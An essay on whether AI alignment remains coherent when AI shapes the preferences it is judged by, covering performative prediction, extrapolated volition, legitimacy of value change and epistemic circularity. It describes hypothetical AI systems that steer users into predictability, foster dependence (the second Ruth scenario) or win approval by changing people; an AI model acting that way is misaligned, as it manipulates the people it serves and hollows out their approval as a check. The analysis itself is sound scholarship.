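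These results refute the claim that a target can't be definite if the AI affects it. They don't show that people's values behave like the first row. The basic theory assumes that a model produces the same reaction whenever someone deploys it. But people have memories, so a town that has learned to love chillies may still love them after the assistant cuts back.

### How much of the target is the AI's doing?

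At the stable point of two chillies, people would have wanted one anyway and want the other because of the assistant's influence. Whenever there is a single stable point and $a$ isn't zero, the AI's share of the target is $\varepsilon$. This share helps clarify the gap in the circularity objection between an AI that *helps* to set its standard and one that sets it alone. The AI sets half the standard when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and nine tenths when it is 0.9, but the target is definite in both cases and disappears only when $\varepsilon$ reaches 1.

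It becomes fragile before then. If $a$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.9, the stable point is ten chillies. Raising $a$ by 0.1 would move the stable point by one chilli, compared with 0.2 of a chilli if $\varepsilon$ were 0.5. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.9 to 0.95 would double it to twenty. A critic who expects AI's influence to keep growing could therefore reasonably worry that small accidents will determine where people end up, even if the target never becomes incoherent.

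We don't know what $\varepsilon$ is for real values, and the persuasion experiments don't tell us.

Even a definite target may not be a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where nothing we hear challenges what we already believe. Surveys in the town would show that people want two chillies and get two, but not that they might have been just as happy with one.

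### Predictable people are easier to match

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a model can reduce its error. It can learn, by fitting people as they are now, or steer, by moving them to where they are easier to predict. Steering adds nothing in the chilli example, where the error at the stable point is already zero, but it can reduce error further when people are partly unpredictable.

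Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. A viewer who chooses between a thriller and a comedy every evening can stand in for the coin. Left alone, he picks the thriller 60% of the time. The film service forecasts the probability that he will pick the thriller and arranges its screen accordingly. For every ten percentage points the forecast is above 50%, the arrangement makes him two points more likely to pick the thriller.

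The stable forecast, 62.5%, is accurate. But the forecast with the smallest average squared error is 66.7%, even though he then picks the thriller only 63.3% of the time. Exaggerating reduces the error because it makes his choices more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. The error falls only from 0.234 to 0.233 because the service has little influence on him.

With more influence, the gain can be large. In Perdomo's 2025 example, the chance of an outcome is always within one percentage point of the forecast. If the service forecasts a 50% chance that the viewer picks the thriller over the comedy, his chance of doing so stays near 50%, and the average squared error is 0.25. If it forecasts 100%, he picks the thriller 99% of the time, and the error falls to 0.01. A forecast of 0% does equally well, because he then picks the comedy 99% of the time. An optimiser would push him to one extreme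 or the other, and its objective would not favour either.

The same example shows that predictions can be right on average and still provide little information. A predictor that hovers around 50% is right on average, but its forecasts don't distinguish one evening's choice from another's, and any fixed forecast would have about the same error or less.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents may acquire hidden incentives to make people's preferences more predictable. This would be a more deliberate version of the reverse alignment that *The message hidden within the pattern* describes.

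An AI has this incentive only if its objective accounts for its own influence. Ordinary refitting treats the latest data as given, so it looks for stable points, not optimal ones. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, suggest that such procedures could be safer. The stable point that refitting reaches depends on accidents such as where it started, and the AI doesn't choose that point to serve any goal.

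A developer who avoids steering people on purpose may still change them in ways that nobody would have chosen. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that retraining can converge to the model with the largest error, when we judge each model on the data it would itself produce.

### Parents, teachers, doctors and books

People have long shaped those they serve, often deliberately. Kanwal and Tran trace the idea to Aristotle, who thought moral education should train people's desires through habit. Modern schools try to teach tolerance and fairness, and a doctor who treats an addiction tries to change what the patient wants.

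A woman who hated practising the piano at eight may play for pleasure every evening at thirty, and her pleasure may be partly her teacher's doing. We can still ask whether he served her well, and the answer could be no, perhaps because he humiliated her into practising. A cult leader's followers may be just as grateful to him as she is to her teacher. We can tell the two cases apart because we consider more than gratitude, including what the teacher did to make her practise, whether she could have stopped, and how the rest of her life went.

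This is a good reply to the claim that shaping people makes it meaningless to talk about serving them well. But it doesn't support defining alignment as people's approval after they have been shaped, since the cult leader has that approval too.

The forum post *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* compares alignment to raising children and staying married, which nobody solves once and for all. After twenty years your spouse may share only some of the values of the person you married, and a good marriage keeps adjusting. One commenter replies that a system that could reliably manage and renegotiate in this way would count as a solution, and that the goal isn't incoherent. I think keeping a house warm is a simpler example of a coherent goal that is never finished, since we know what it means to do it well.

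The writer also points out that parents are usually cleverer than their children and still struggle to guide them, whereas advanced AI systems may be cleverer than the people trying to guide them. When AI influences people's values, however, it is in the parent's role. Critics give three reasons why AI may differ from an ordinary parent or teacher.

A change to a popular AI system can affect millions of people at once, while a bad teacher affects thirty children a year. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which changing what people saw shifted the emotions they expressed. But scale doesn't make any one person's wishes less definite, and some books have shaped billions of readers. The problem with scale is that it leaves fewer people outside the influence for comparison. Such comparisons are still possible for some technologies. Kanwal and Tran also cite a randomised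 study, conducted before the 2018 US election, in which people who gave up Facebook became less polarised and reported greater well-being.

Influence is harder to escape when it comes from a single source. A child with a domineering father still meets teachers, friends and novels. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe performative power, which is the most that a firm could change its average user by altering its algorithm. In a simple market model, a monopoly has the most power, personalisation increases a firm's power, and outside options reduce it. If two firms offer interchangeable services, neither has any power, because users can switch.

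This is less reassuring for values than for prices, because people whose tastes have changed may see no reason to leave. Competition also may not reduce the firms' combined influence. Suppose the town has two meal-planning assistants, each with half the influence of the original one, and both refit to the same public. The town still ends up at two chillies. Competing companies act as separate sources of influence only if their systems push people in different directions.

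**Optimisation pressure.** An AI in training can try huge numbers of answers, and training reinforces whatever scores well. A novel, by contrast, doesn't change in response to its reader. A teacher can adapt to her pupils, but her salary doesn't usually depend on how much they like her. The closest human comparison may be an uncle who wins a child's affection with sweets. We still know what it would mean for him to serve the child well, but we stop treating the child's affection as good evidence that he does.

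All three differences could increase $\varepsilon$ or make approval less informative, but none makes it meaningless to ask whether an AI serves people well.

### Which versions of the objection survive?

AI's influence on people's preferences does not show that, in general, there is no fact about what they want. A narrower claim holds: there is no such fact when the AI's choice determines which preferences a person will have and nothing about the person favours one outcome. Someone then has to make a choice that the facts do not settle. That may be a serious responsibility if the choice is between two ways of life, but it is a familiar kind.

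A definition of alignment as nothing more than a match between an AI and people is coherent, but it is still fully open to the objection that an AI can match people by changing them. The film service meets this definition better by making its viewer predictable than by understanding him. A better definition would have to take into account how the match came about.

The worries about lost means of checking and lost moral authority do not depend on alignment being incoherent. If anything, they count against incoherence. A shopkeeper can lose her ability to check a tax threshold only if there is a correct threshold, and a critic who thinks AI has corrupted people's values assumes they had values to corrupt. The comparison with teachers does raise some difficulty for the worry about authority, because the critic has to explain why an assistant is more like the cult leader than the piano teacher.

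Großmann prefers to judge an assistant by a target fixed in advance. If the town's developers did this, their assistant might serve one chilli forever, even after people had come to like one and a half.

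## Can the standard be set beyond the AI's influence?

An external anchor is a standard for judging an AI, and the AI's own influence does not set it. An assistant that always serves one chilli has a standard it can't influence, but a poor one, because people's tastes can also change for good reasons. A useful anchor would still let people learn and change their minds. Most proposals replace what people want now with something that is harder for an assistant to influence.

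### What people would want if they knew more

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines a man called Fred who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so there is a clear sense in which Fred wants B. Yudkowsky proposed that a future superintelligence should treat all of humanity's wishes this way. It would work out what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people ...", and had matured further together. It would then act where those wishes agree. Its first job would be to find out what people would want to replace it with, so that the programmers' mistakes needn't last.

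This is the most ambitious form of privileged reward, which scores everything by one chosen set of standards. The cases of Bob and Diana suggest that correcting people's beliefs can undo influence that relied on falsehoods, but that a fully informed person may still love whatever their assistant has trained them to love.

Critics also object that the result may depend on the order in which people hear the arguments. Suppose a woman gives animals' interests a weight of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An argument about suffering moves anyone at 0.4 or above to 0.9, and an argument about human needs moves anyone at 0.6 or below to 0.1. People outside an argument's range find it unconvincing. She therefore ends at 0.9 if she hears the argument about suffering first, and at 0.1 if she hears it second.

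| Where she starts | Suffering first | Human needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ends at 0.9 | ends at 0.1 |
| 0.7 | ends at 0.9 | ends at 0.9 |

Starting from 0.5, she hears both arguments whichever comes first, so "what she would think if she knew more" has two answers, one for each order. An AI that ran the extrapolation would choose the answer by choosing the order. The second row is more worrying for an external anchor, because an assistant that had nudged her from 0.5 to 0.7 beforehand would have determined the result, which would then be presented as her considered view.

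Yudkowsky anticipated some of this. He uses "spread" for cases where the extrapolation becomes unpredictable, and says the AI should then leave options open and wait for people to decide. An AI could try many orders and act only on the conclusions they all lead to. It would then take no side on animals for the woman at 0.5, which seems right. But it would find no spread for the woman at 0.7 unless it also varied her starting point to allow for her assistant's influence. If it varied her starting point too much, the different versions of her might agree on hardly anything.

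He also accepts that different reasonable starting procedures could lead to different endpoints, each best by its own criterion, and he is content with any endpoint where life is good. This fairly answers anyone who demands a unique result, but it requires some way to tell a good future from a bad one, which the extrapolation was supposed to provide.

The recursive problem also appears in the essay, because the AI would have to predict what people will come to value, while its own actions would be among the main forces shaping those values. In 2004, Yudkowsky was still working out how to keep this from becoming "an infinite recursion".

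Nobody can yet carry out the procedure, which might need a complete readout of a person's brain, so developers who appeal to idealised preferences are guessing. Yudkowsky himself wouldn't let a human helper go far beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too fond of running their lives. A company whose assistant guesses what its customers would "really" want has the same weaknesses, and it also has a financial interest in the answer.

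### Giving past and future selves a say

People can't simply consult their current values before an experience that is transformative in L. A. Paul's sense, because they will have different values when they live with the result. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the blog Open for Debate, Richard Pettigrew defends weighing past, present and future selves together. The present self decides for all of them, and owes something to the future selves because they will bear the consequences. It may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it.

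Suppose a woman scores staying in her home town at 7, and always would. She scores emigrating at 4 now, but would score it at 9 after a few years abroad. If her present self has weight $w$ and her future self has the rest, emigrating is better when

$$4w + 9(1 - w) > 7$$

which means when $w$ is below 0.4. Pettigrew doesn't say what $w$ should be. He thinks our duties to our other selves rule out ignoring any self whom the decision affects or to whom we owe a debt, but leave a lot of room beyond that.

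This freedom may be a strength for a person choosing alone, but it causes trouble when an AI can influence the future self. Suppose an assistant could make the woman adore her new country, so that her future self would score emigrating at 19. Emigrating would then win whenever $w$ was below 0.8. The more devoted an AI can make people to an outcome, the stronger the case for bringing it about. Real-time reward came to favour converting Bob in the same way. Pettigrew's defenders could give less weight to selves that an AI has shaped, but they would need to explain which kinds of shaping count against a self, and aggregation doesn't supply that explanation.

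A person's past selves are the only ones that today's assistant can't change, so giving weight to what they wanted limits how far the assistant can shift the standard. But it also gives weight to wishes the person has outgrown, such as wanting to be a ballerina at age eight. The protection will also weaken with each generation, because someone who has talked to AI systems since early childhood has hardly any past selves from before they began.

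### What the role requires

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers align each AI system with the standards of its role instead of with preferences. A doctor's role sets such a standard, and one patient's new taste for sleeping pills doesn't make prescribing more of them better medicine. A narrow AI system, such as one that translates contracts, would have to meet the criteria for that task, while a general assistant would have to match the ideal of a good assistant. The researchers want many systems, each following norms that people have agreed for it, rather than one powerful system that serves humanity's combined preferences.

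This would change what developers ask raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise current training for confusing people's judgements about a particular norm with their overall preferences. The same person can respond differently to "Is this answer accurate?" and "Which answer do you prefer?", and a rater charmed by an assistant may still answer the first question properly.

Role-based standards also help when a person's preferences don't settle what the assistant should do. A good assistant would probably suggest that the man with the empty weekends try both climbing and pottery before it booked a year of either. It wouldn't need to know what he will want in June to suggest this.

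An assistant can't lower the standard for its role by winning over one user, but AI systems together might lower it by changing what the public expects. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards, but those people use AI too. Standards for new roles are especially vulnerable to this influence. Doctors had professional ethics long before chatbots, but there is no inherited standard for an AI companion, and many people will learn what to expect of one from the first one they use. Standards for old roles have a different problem, which is that they carry the assumptions of the time that formed them. A 1955 manual for secretaries, for example, would be a poor guide to how an AI assistant should behave.

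### Principles from a fair process

People who disagree about values may still be able to agree on how to choose rules. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling argue that AI should be aligned with principles chosen through a fair process. They reject the idea that an AI should simply follow human intentions, and the popular formula that it should be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both give too little guidance to systems that deal with many parties at once, and that both rest on the wrong kind of justification.

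Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested one such process on 2,508 people in five studies. The veil of ignorance, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, means choosing rules without knowing which position you will occupy under them. Participants behind the veil were more likely than those who knew their position to choose principles that put the worst-off first, and to endorse them on reflection. The difference came from thinking more about fairness, not from political views or attitudes to risk.

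The veil removes self-interest as a source of bias, but people behind it keep their values. If assistants had taught everyone that convenience matters more than privacy, participants would bring that view with them. Organisers could tell participants that they might turn out to be someone whom an AI had manipulated. People who took that possibility seriously might well choose rules against manipulation, but they would still rely on their own idea of what manipulation is.

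As Großmann objects, relying on a fair process moves the problem to defining fairness, and definitions of fairness do conflict. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on value alignment, uses the philosopher John Broome's principle that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. If one patient's claim to a kidney is twice as strong as another's, that principle might call for a lottery with odds of two to one, while a committee that always helped the strongest claimant would give that patient the kidney outright. But moving a problem can make it easier. Many people who disagree about abortion agree about how to count votes, and an AI company that wanted to shift abortion policy would find it harder to change their minds about counting votes than about abortion.

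Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, say people can have reason to accept a decision they disagree with if the decision-maker is probably right, as a surgeon is, or if the procedure is legitimate, as an election is. They argue that on controversial moral questions, two methods now in use, RLHF and constitutional AI, give people neither kind of reason.

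Schuster and Kilov's hardest case is a constitution that the public helped to write. Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and they cast 38,252 votes. Schuster and Kilov imagine a similar exercise for an AI that advises judges on sentencing, in which people properly debate and approve the principle that the common good comes first. After training, the AI recommends long sentences for minor drug offences. The participants couldn't have foreseen this, and they can't find out how the system reached its recommendations, so Schuster and Kilov conclude that the participants' votes don't make the sentences legitimate.

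Schuster and Kilov grant Gabriel and Keeling's point that an agreed fair procedure could give people a political reason to accept an AI's decisions. But any principles must still be trained into a model, so the objection applies however well they are chosen. Parliaments can't foresee every use of their laws either, but courts give reasons and people can appeal. Schuster and Kilov want something similar for AI, with indirect democratic oversight and systems that can honestly justify their decisions. Reasons and appeals would also help correct principles that people had chosen under an AI's influence.

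### Two ways to fill an evening

Some researchers give up looking for a fixed target and judge the change itself. Suppose Ruth, who has just retired, asks an assistant how to fill her evenings. In one version, it introduces her to opera by explaining the plots, suggesting a short opera to start with and finding a local group that goes together. A year later she has a season ticket and rarely opens the assistant. In the other version, the assistant fills the evenings itself. It remembers everything she tells it and tends to break off just when she wants to hear more. A year later she talks to it for four hours a night, seldom sees her friends and is restless when it is offline.

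Ruth wanted neither result at the start, and in both versions she says she is glad about the change, so we can't distinguish the two assistants by whether she approves.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) discusses a similar difficulty with nudges, small changes in how choices are presented that steer people without forcing them. The usual test is whether a nudge makes people better off as they themselves judge it. This works when people already know what they want, as when a sign helps them find the exit, and when they want help with self-control. Sunstein separates these from cases where the nudge produces the preference people later hold, and says the test needs more work there. Both versions of Ruth's story are cases of this kind.

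In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran propose five limits on how an AI may change people while it tries to improve their well-being. As in the DR-MDP, $\theta_t$ stands for the person's preferences at time $t$, but here those preferences have several layers, from passing wants to lasting values.

- **Inner coherence.** The layers of a person's preferences should not conflict too much. If $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures the conflict at each step, the total over time must stay below a set tolerance.
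- **Reflective endorsement.** Looking back from the end of the period, the person should not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- **Bounded influence.** The AI should not move people's preferences too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors in the beliefs behind people's preferences should not be expected to grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** When the AI is unsure what someone wants, it should favour keeping that person's options open.

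Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* proposes judging a change of values by how it came about, not by whether the new values are good. Ammann calls a change legitimate if the process meets certain standards, much as political philosophers call a government legitimate because of how it gained power. The main standard is self-determination, meaning how far the person directed the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. On this view, an AI should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

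| Criterion | Assistant that teaches opera | Assistant that creates dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | passes, after some dull first acts | fails while Ruth misses her friends, passes if she stops caring about them |
| Reflective endorsement | passes | passes, if she is still glad at the end |
| Bounded influence | depends on the baseline | depends on the baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | passes | passes, if it tells her nothing false |
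| Empowerment | passes | fails |
| Ammann's legitimacy | passes | fails |

### Which criteria do the work?

An AI could satisfy inner coherence and reflective endorsement by completing the change it has begun in a person. Ruth feels torn when she is half dependent on the AI, but she may not once she is wholly dependent. Kanwal and Tran measure the person's dissatisfaction at the end, after the AI has had all its time to influence them. On its own, this measure has the same weakness as final reward.

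Bounded influence is supposed to prevent that. Let $\pi$ be the AI's policy and $\pi_0$ the baseline. Kanwal and Tran define the influence at time $t$ as the distance $d$ between the average preferences under each, and limit the total to a budget $B$:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big), \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta(t) \leq B$$

This gives odd results in Ruth's case. Suppose each assistant moves one of her preferences half a point from the baseline, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each step is a week. A love of opera that lasts ten years uses 260 points of the budget, while a dependence that ends after 13 weeks uses 6.5. The formula counts the love of opera as 40 times as much influence because it counts a lasting change again every week. Most successful teaching is meant to produce lasting changes.

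Comparing averages can also hide influence. Suppose Ruth would have stayed at 0.5 on opera, and an assistant has an even chance of moving her to 0 or to 1. Her average is still 0.5, so the measured influence on her is zero, though the assistant is certain to change her a great deal. As written, the limit Kanwal and Tran set on $\Delta(t)$ at each step restricts how far she can be from the baseline, however slowly she got there, although they describe it as a limit on speed.

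They present the formulas as a sketch, and others could repair all of these faults. A better measure of distance still wouldn't distinguish the two assistants, because both changed Ruth a great deal, but a different baseline could. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor instead of no intervention. A good opera teacher would have changed Ruth about as much as the first assistant did, so by that baseline its influence is close to zero. A good friend would not have kept her at home for a year, as the second assistant did, so by that baseline its influence is large. But choosing these baselines requires deciding what good teachers and good friends do, so the formula's result depends on an ethical judgement already made in the baseline.

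Epistemic integrity rules out a lot of manipulation, such as telling Ruth that her friends have stopped asking after her, but it doesn't rule out a companion that is honest and very hard to leave. An assistant can also break the constraint through other people's mistakes, because it forbids any growth in errors, whoever caused them. If Ruth's brother tells her that operas always last five hours, an assistant that didn't correct the mistake would break the rule.

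Empowerment separates the two cases best because it concerns what Ruth can do, not what she says. In the opera version, she has a new interest, new company and the ability to enjoy both without the assistant, while in the other version she has lost ways to spend an evening. But empowerment is the least developed of the five. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for it and invoke it only when the AI is unsure what the person wants, so an assistant that was confident Ruth wanted its company would have no such reason to hold back. I think developers should apply it in every case, and most strictly when the AI's confidence comes mainly from its own influence on the person.

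Ammann's test gives similar answers for a different reason. Ruth could have stopped going to the opera after the first dull act. She may have started the nightly conversations just as freely, but they became harder to give up each month. The second half of Ammann's rule also covers an assistant that does too little. If the assistant had kept recommending thrillers because Ruth watched them in January, and hidden everything else from her, it might have prevented a change she would have made on her own.

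The test doesn't settle every case. Suppose a video app fills Ruth's feed with arias because they keep her watching, and she comes to love opera. She never set out to like it, and the company was thinking of its advertisers, but she could have closed the app. Ammann discusses a similar case about jazz and finds it neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. The test also rules out some changes that most people would welcome. Ammann accepts that it would normally forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful.

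### Sour grapes

Philosophers and economists worried about preferences produced by circumstances long before chatbots existed. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls such preferences adaptive, meaning that people stop wanting what they can't have, usually without noticing. One sign of an adaptive preference is that it reverses when the option becomes available. If someone brings a ladder and the fox eats happily, he had only resigned himself to going without. Someone whose preference changed because they learned something tends to keep it when more options appear.

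Elster's sign of adaptation helps with one version of Ruth. Perhaps she talks to her assistant every night because nobody rings her. If a friend invites her to dinner and she goes gladly, her contentment with the assistant was a way of making do. But if she were dependent on the assistant, she would turn the invitation down. Her preference would survive the new option, as would a learned preference like her love of opera, so Elster's sign doesn't distinguish the two. It detects people who have adjusted to a lack of choices, but an AI can also shape preferences by making one choice very hard to leave.

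Amartya Sen was more concerned with people who have learned from deprivation to want little. He cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which widows complained of poor health far less often than widowers, although widows were a notably deprived group. Sen proposed looking at what people are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or moving about freely, and giving less weight to how satisfied they feel. Kanwal and Tran's empowerment criterion is similar in spirit.

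Adaptive preferences also make it harder to defend leaving people alone. *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture* (Kniess, 2021) points out that governments which nudge people towards goals those people already hold take the goals as given, although the social environment helps to form goals as well as choices. Suppose a woman grew up believing that women shouldn't manage money, and an assistant teaches her to run her own accounts. The assistant's influence is large compared with no intervention, so a strict limit on influence would forbid the teaching. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where people's existing path contains harms such as discrimination or addiction, and write that intervening there may be necessary to preserve people's agency.

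The concession is right but easy to abuse, because anyone who wants to override a preference can call it adaptive. A company could say that its customers value privacy only because they grew up with clumsy technology, and then try to change that preference. Ammann's test offers some protection. The assistant can show the woman how a bank account works, introduce her to other women who run their own, and leave her to decide. If she still wants her husband to handle the money, the assistant should stop, even if it suspects that her preference is still adaptive.

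### Can AI shape the criteria too?

People choose all of these criteria, and AI can influence those people. If millions of lonely people spend their evenings with AI companions, the next generation may find nothing worrying in the second version of Ruth's story and call it friendship. Kanwal and Tran leave the tolerances, the baseline and the measures of distance open, and say that each choice reflects normative commitments as well as facts. A critic can ask what standard we would use to check whether AI had distorted those commitments, then how we would check whether AI had distorted that standard, and so on without end.

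A regress like this is harmful if each check must be validated by another before it can be used, but most checks don't work that way. Ruth can find out whether she can manage without her assistant by switching it off for a fortnight. She doesn't first have to prove that her concept of dependence is free of AI influence. If someone has a particular reason to think it isn't, such as an AI company having written the leaflet that taught her the concept, she can look into that while relying for the moment on other things she believes. Similarly, a court's judgment stands until someone has grounds for an appeal, even though there is no infinite series of higher courts above it.

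The regress becomes dangerous when one influence pushes all the levels in the same direction at once: Ruth's habits, her idea of friendship, the professional code for companion apps, and the views of the people who revise the code. Appeals similarly do little good if the same person has picked every judge. The levels change at different speeds, which gives some protection. A habit can form in weeks, while a professional code may take years to change and a constitution decades, so an assistant that changed its users quickly would still be held to standards that predate it. That protection shrinks if the people who write codes and constitutions use the same few AI systems to draft them.

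The criteria also differ in what an AI gains by persuading people. If the standard is whether Ruth approves, an assistant can meet it by changing her mind. If the standard is whether she can stop using it, convincing her that she can isn't enough, because two weeks without the assistant might show that she can't. The AI would have to persuade people to stop caring about the result or to stop running the test. It might succeed, but it would have to persuade many people besides Ruth, including some who don't use it.

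## Can people check an AI with judgement that AI has shaped?

Ruth can switch off her assistant for two weeks, but someone then has to judge how well she managed, and that person may have learned from an AI what managing well looks like. The difficulty also arises with questions of fact. A man asks his assistant why his old dog is limping, and it says the dog has a sprain and needs two weeks' rest. A few days later he asks whether that was good advice, and the assistant says it was, which reassures him but gives him very little new evidence.

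### Asking a source about itself

In *Epistemic Circularity*, the philosopher William Alston (1986) asks how we could show that our senses are reliable. If someone reports a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, Alston can go and look, but then he is using sight to test sight. A camera doesn't help, because someone has to look at the photographs. An argument is epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises from that same source.

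Alston calls a source *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to rely on the source itself. The senses, memory and reasoning are probably all basic, but he doesn't conclude that we should stop trusting them. If seeing a tree justifies believing it is there, without any earlier proof that eyes are reliable, then a long record of accurate sightings can justify trusting one's eyes, even though the reasoning is circular. But the record can't persuade someone who really doubts their eyes, because they will doubt the record too.

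Alston's view gives little help in choosing whom to trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains that a believer in crystal balls can make the same argument, that if the ball is reliable, its record will show it. The article also discusses the idea that circular arguments can't restore trust once someone has a definite reason to think a source unreliable. Anyone who knows about the persuasion experiments or sycophancy has some such reason to doubt a chatbot.

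An AI assistant isn't a basic source, at least not yet, because the man can also take his dog to a vet. It is more like the fuel gauge in a case that *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) takes from Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne doesn't know whether her gauge is reliable and has no other way to tell how much fuel she has. Each day she reads the gauge, believes it, and notes that it was right again. After ten days she credits it with a perfect record, but she would have given a broken gauge the same record.

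Barnett's other character, Raymond, is on an island where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" Knights and knaves both say yes. If Raymond thought the three types equally likely, a yes raises the chance that the stranger is a knight from 33% to only 40%. He would do better to ask whether two and two make four. A yes to that would raise the chance to 67%, because Raymond already knows the answer and a knave would get it wrong.

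Barnett argues, with qualifications, that it is a mistake to trust an unverified source about anything, and that asking a source about itself poses no special problem. On this view, the man went wrong when he first accepted that the dog had a sprain. If he had already found the assistant accurate on many questions he could check in other ways, he would have some reason to believe both of its answers.

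Researchers can also test an AI's account of itself from outside. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes tests of whether a model's description of its own decision is accurate and, by intervening on the model's internal workings, whether the description comes from the process that produced the decision. In the paper's experiment, models of every size learned to make the decisions well, but only the largest began to regain the moderate accuracy its self-descriptions had at the start. An assistant that gives good advice may therefore still explain its reasons poorly.

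### When three opinions are really one

The man's circular check is harmless if other sources can contradict its result. The vet can take an X-ray, a neighbour who breeds dogs can watch this one walk, and the limp may get worse. The check becomes dangerous if the vet's software uses the same AI to read X-rays, the neighbour has just consulted that AI, and the top search result is an article it wrote.

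Suppose a dog owner wants to know whether his dog has arthritis, and he asks three sources that each get such yes-or-no questions wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together less than 1% of the time, and when they agree they will be right more than 98% of the time. If all three repeat one AI, they will always agree and will be wrong 20% of the time, but the owner can't tell the two cases apart just by hearing three matching opinions.

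If every other source on a question relies on an AI, the AI is in practice a basic source for that question. The senses are basic sources too, but they can correct each other, as when a stick that looks bent in water feels straight. An AI's answers can also contradict each other or later events, so even someone with no other source can sometimes discover that the AI is wrong, though it is much harder for them to confirm that it is right.

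### Is the AI part of the person?

Some philosophers would object to treating the man and his assistant as two separate sources. *AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) starts from the extended mind thesis, which Andy Clark and David Chalmers made influential in 1998. According to this thesis, a tool can be part of someone's mind if it does the kind of work a brain does and is always available, as pen and paper are for a mathematician.

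Hernández-Orallo and Vold define a cognitive extender as something outside the body that is closely coupled to a person's thinking and improves it. When the extender is removed, the person loses at least the whole benefit. For example, a translator might score 60 out of 100 alone and 85 with an AI. If she scores 60 again when the AI fails, she has lost the whole benefit. If she scores 50, she has lost more than the benefit, which they call atrophy.

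A translation program extends a translator when she works with it sentence by sentence, leaving it the easy ones and correcting its mistakes. She is outsourcing the work instead if she sends the program a whole novel and prints the result, or learning from it if she studies its phrasing until she can do without it.

*Position: AI as Part of Self* applies this idea to alignment, arguing that if an AI takes part in a person's attention, reasoning and judgement, alignment has to be a property of the human–AI pair. It proposes "cognitive co-regulation", in which the AI and the person constrain each other. For instance, the AI should give its sources and signal its uncertainty, while the person stays responsible for goals and values. The paper attributes skill loss to unstructured delegation rather than to delegation itself, and acknowledges that nobody has directly validated its framework.

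The paper accepts the critic's claim that the person's judgement isn't independent of the AI, which concedes a lot to the circularity objection. We still need to know what the pair should be aligned with. If the pair's own judgement sets the standard, the pair is in Roxanne's position. If the standard is something outside the pair, such as whether the dog recovers, it would work just as well if we still treated the man and the AI as separate.

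The proposal is more useful as advice about what to measure. An AI could give excellent answers while its users lost the ability to tell good answers from bad ones, and a test of the AI alone would not detect this. The paper suggests measuring how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. But someone who rejected every suggestion would diverge most, so it would be more informative to measure how often people reject the bad suggestions and keep the good ones.

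Calling an assistant part of someone's mind also risks giving a company's aims the respect we owe to a person's own thoughts. In *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, Noller (2025) defends a similar view of AI but takes its critics seriously. One of them, Aagaard, objects to the "dogma of harmony", the assumption that people and their tools generally work well together. Another, Haraldsen, points out that many digital tools serve their makers' commercial interests, which can conflict with the user's.

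Hernández-Orallo and Vold recommend designing extenders so that removing them doesn't disable the user. They also recommend that certification focus mainly on what happens when an extender changes or stops working, which requires finding out what people can do without it.

### What people can do when the AI is gone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had been given the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped nearly twice as many.

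But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the AI could help weaker participants meet that requirement. In the second experiment, they fixed this by testing people beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. People chose how to use the AI, so something else about them may explain the difference. A 15-minute session can't destroy a skill built up over years, so the AI group may simply have had less practice just before the test, or got used to quick answers.

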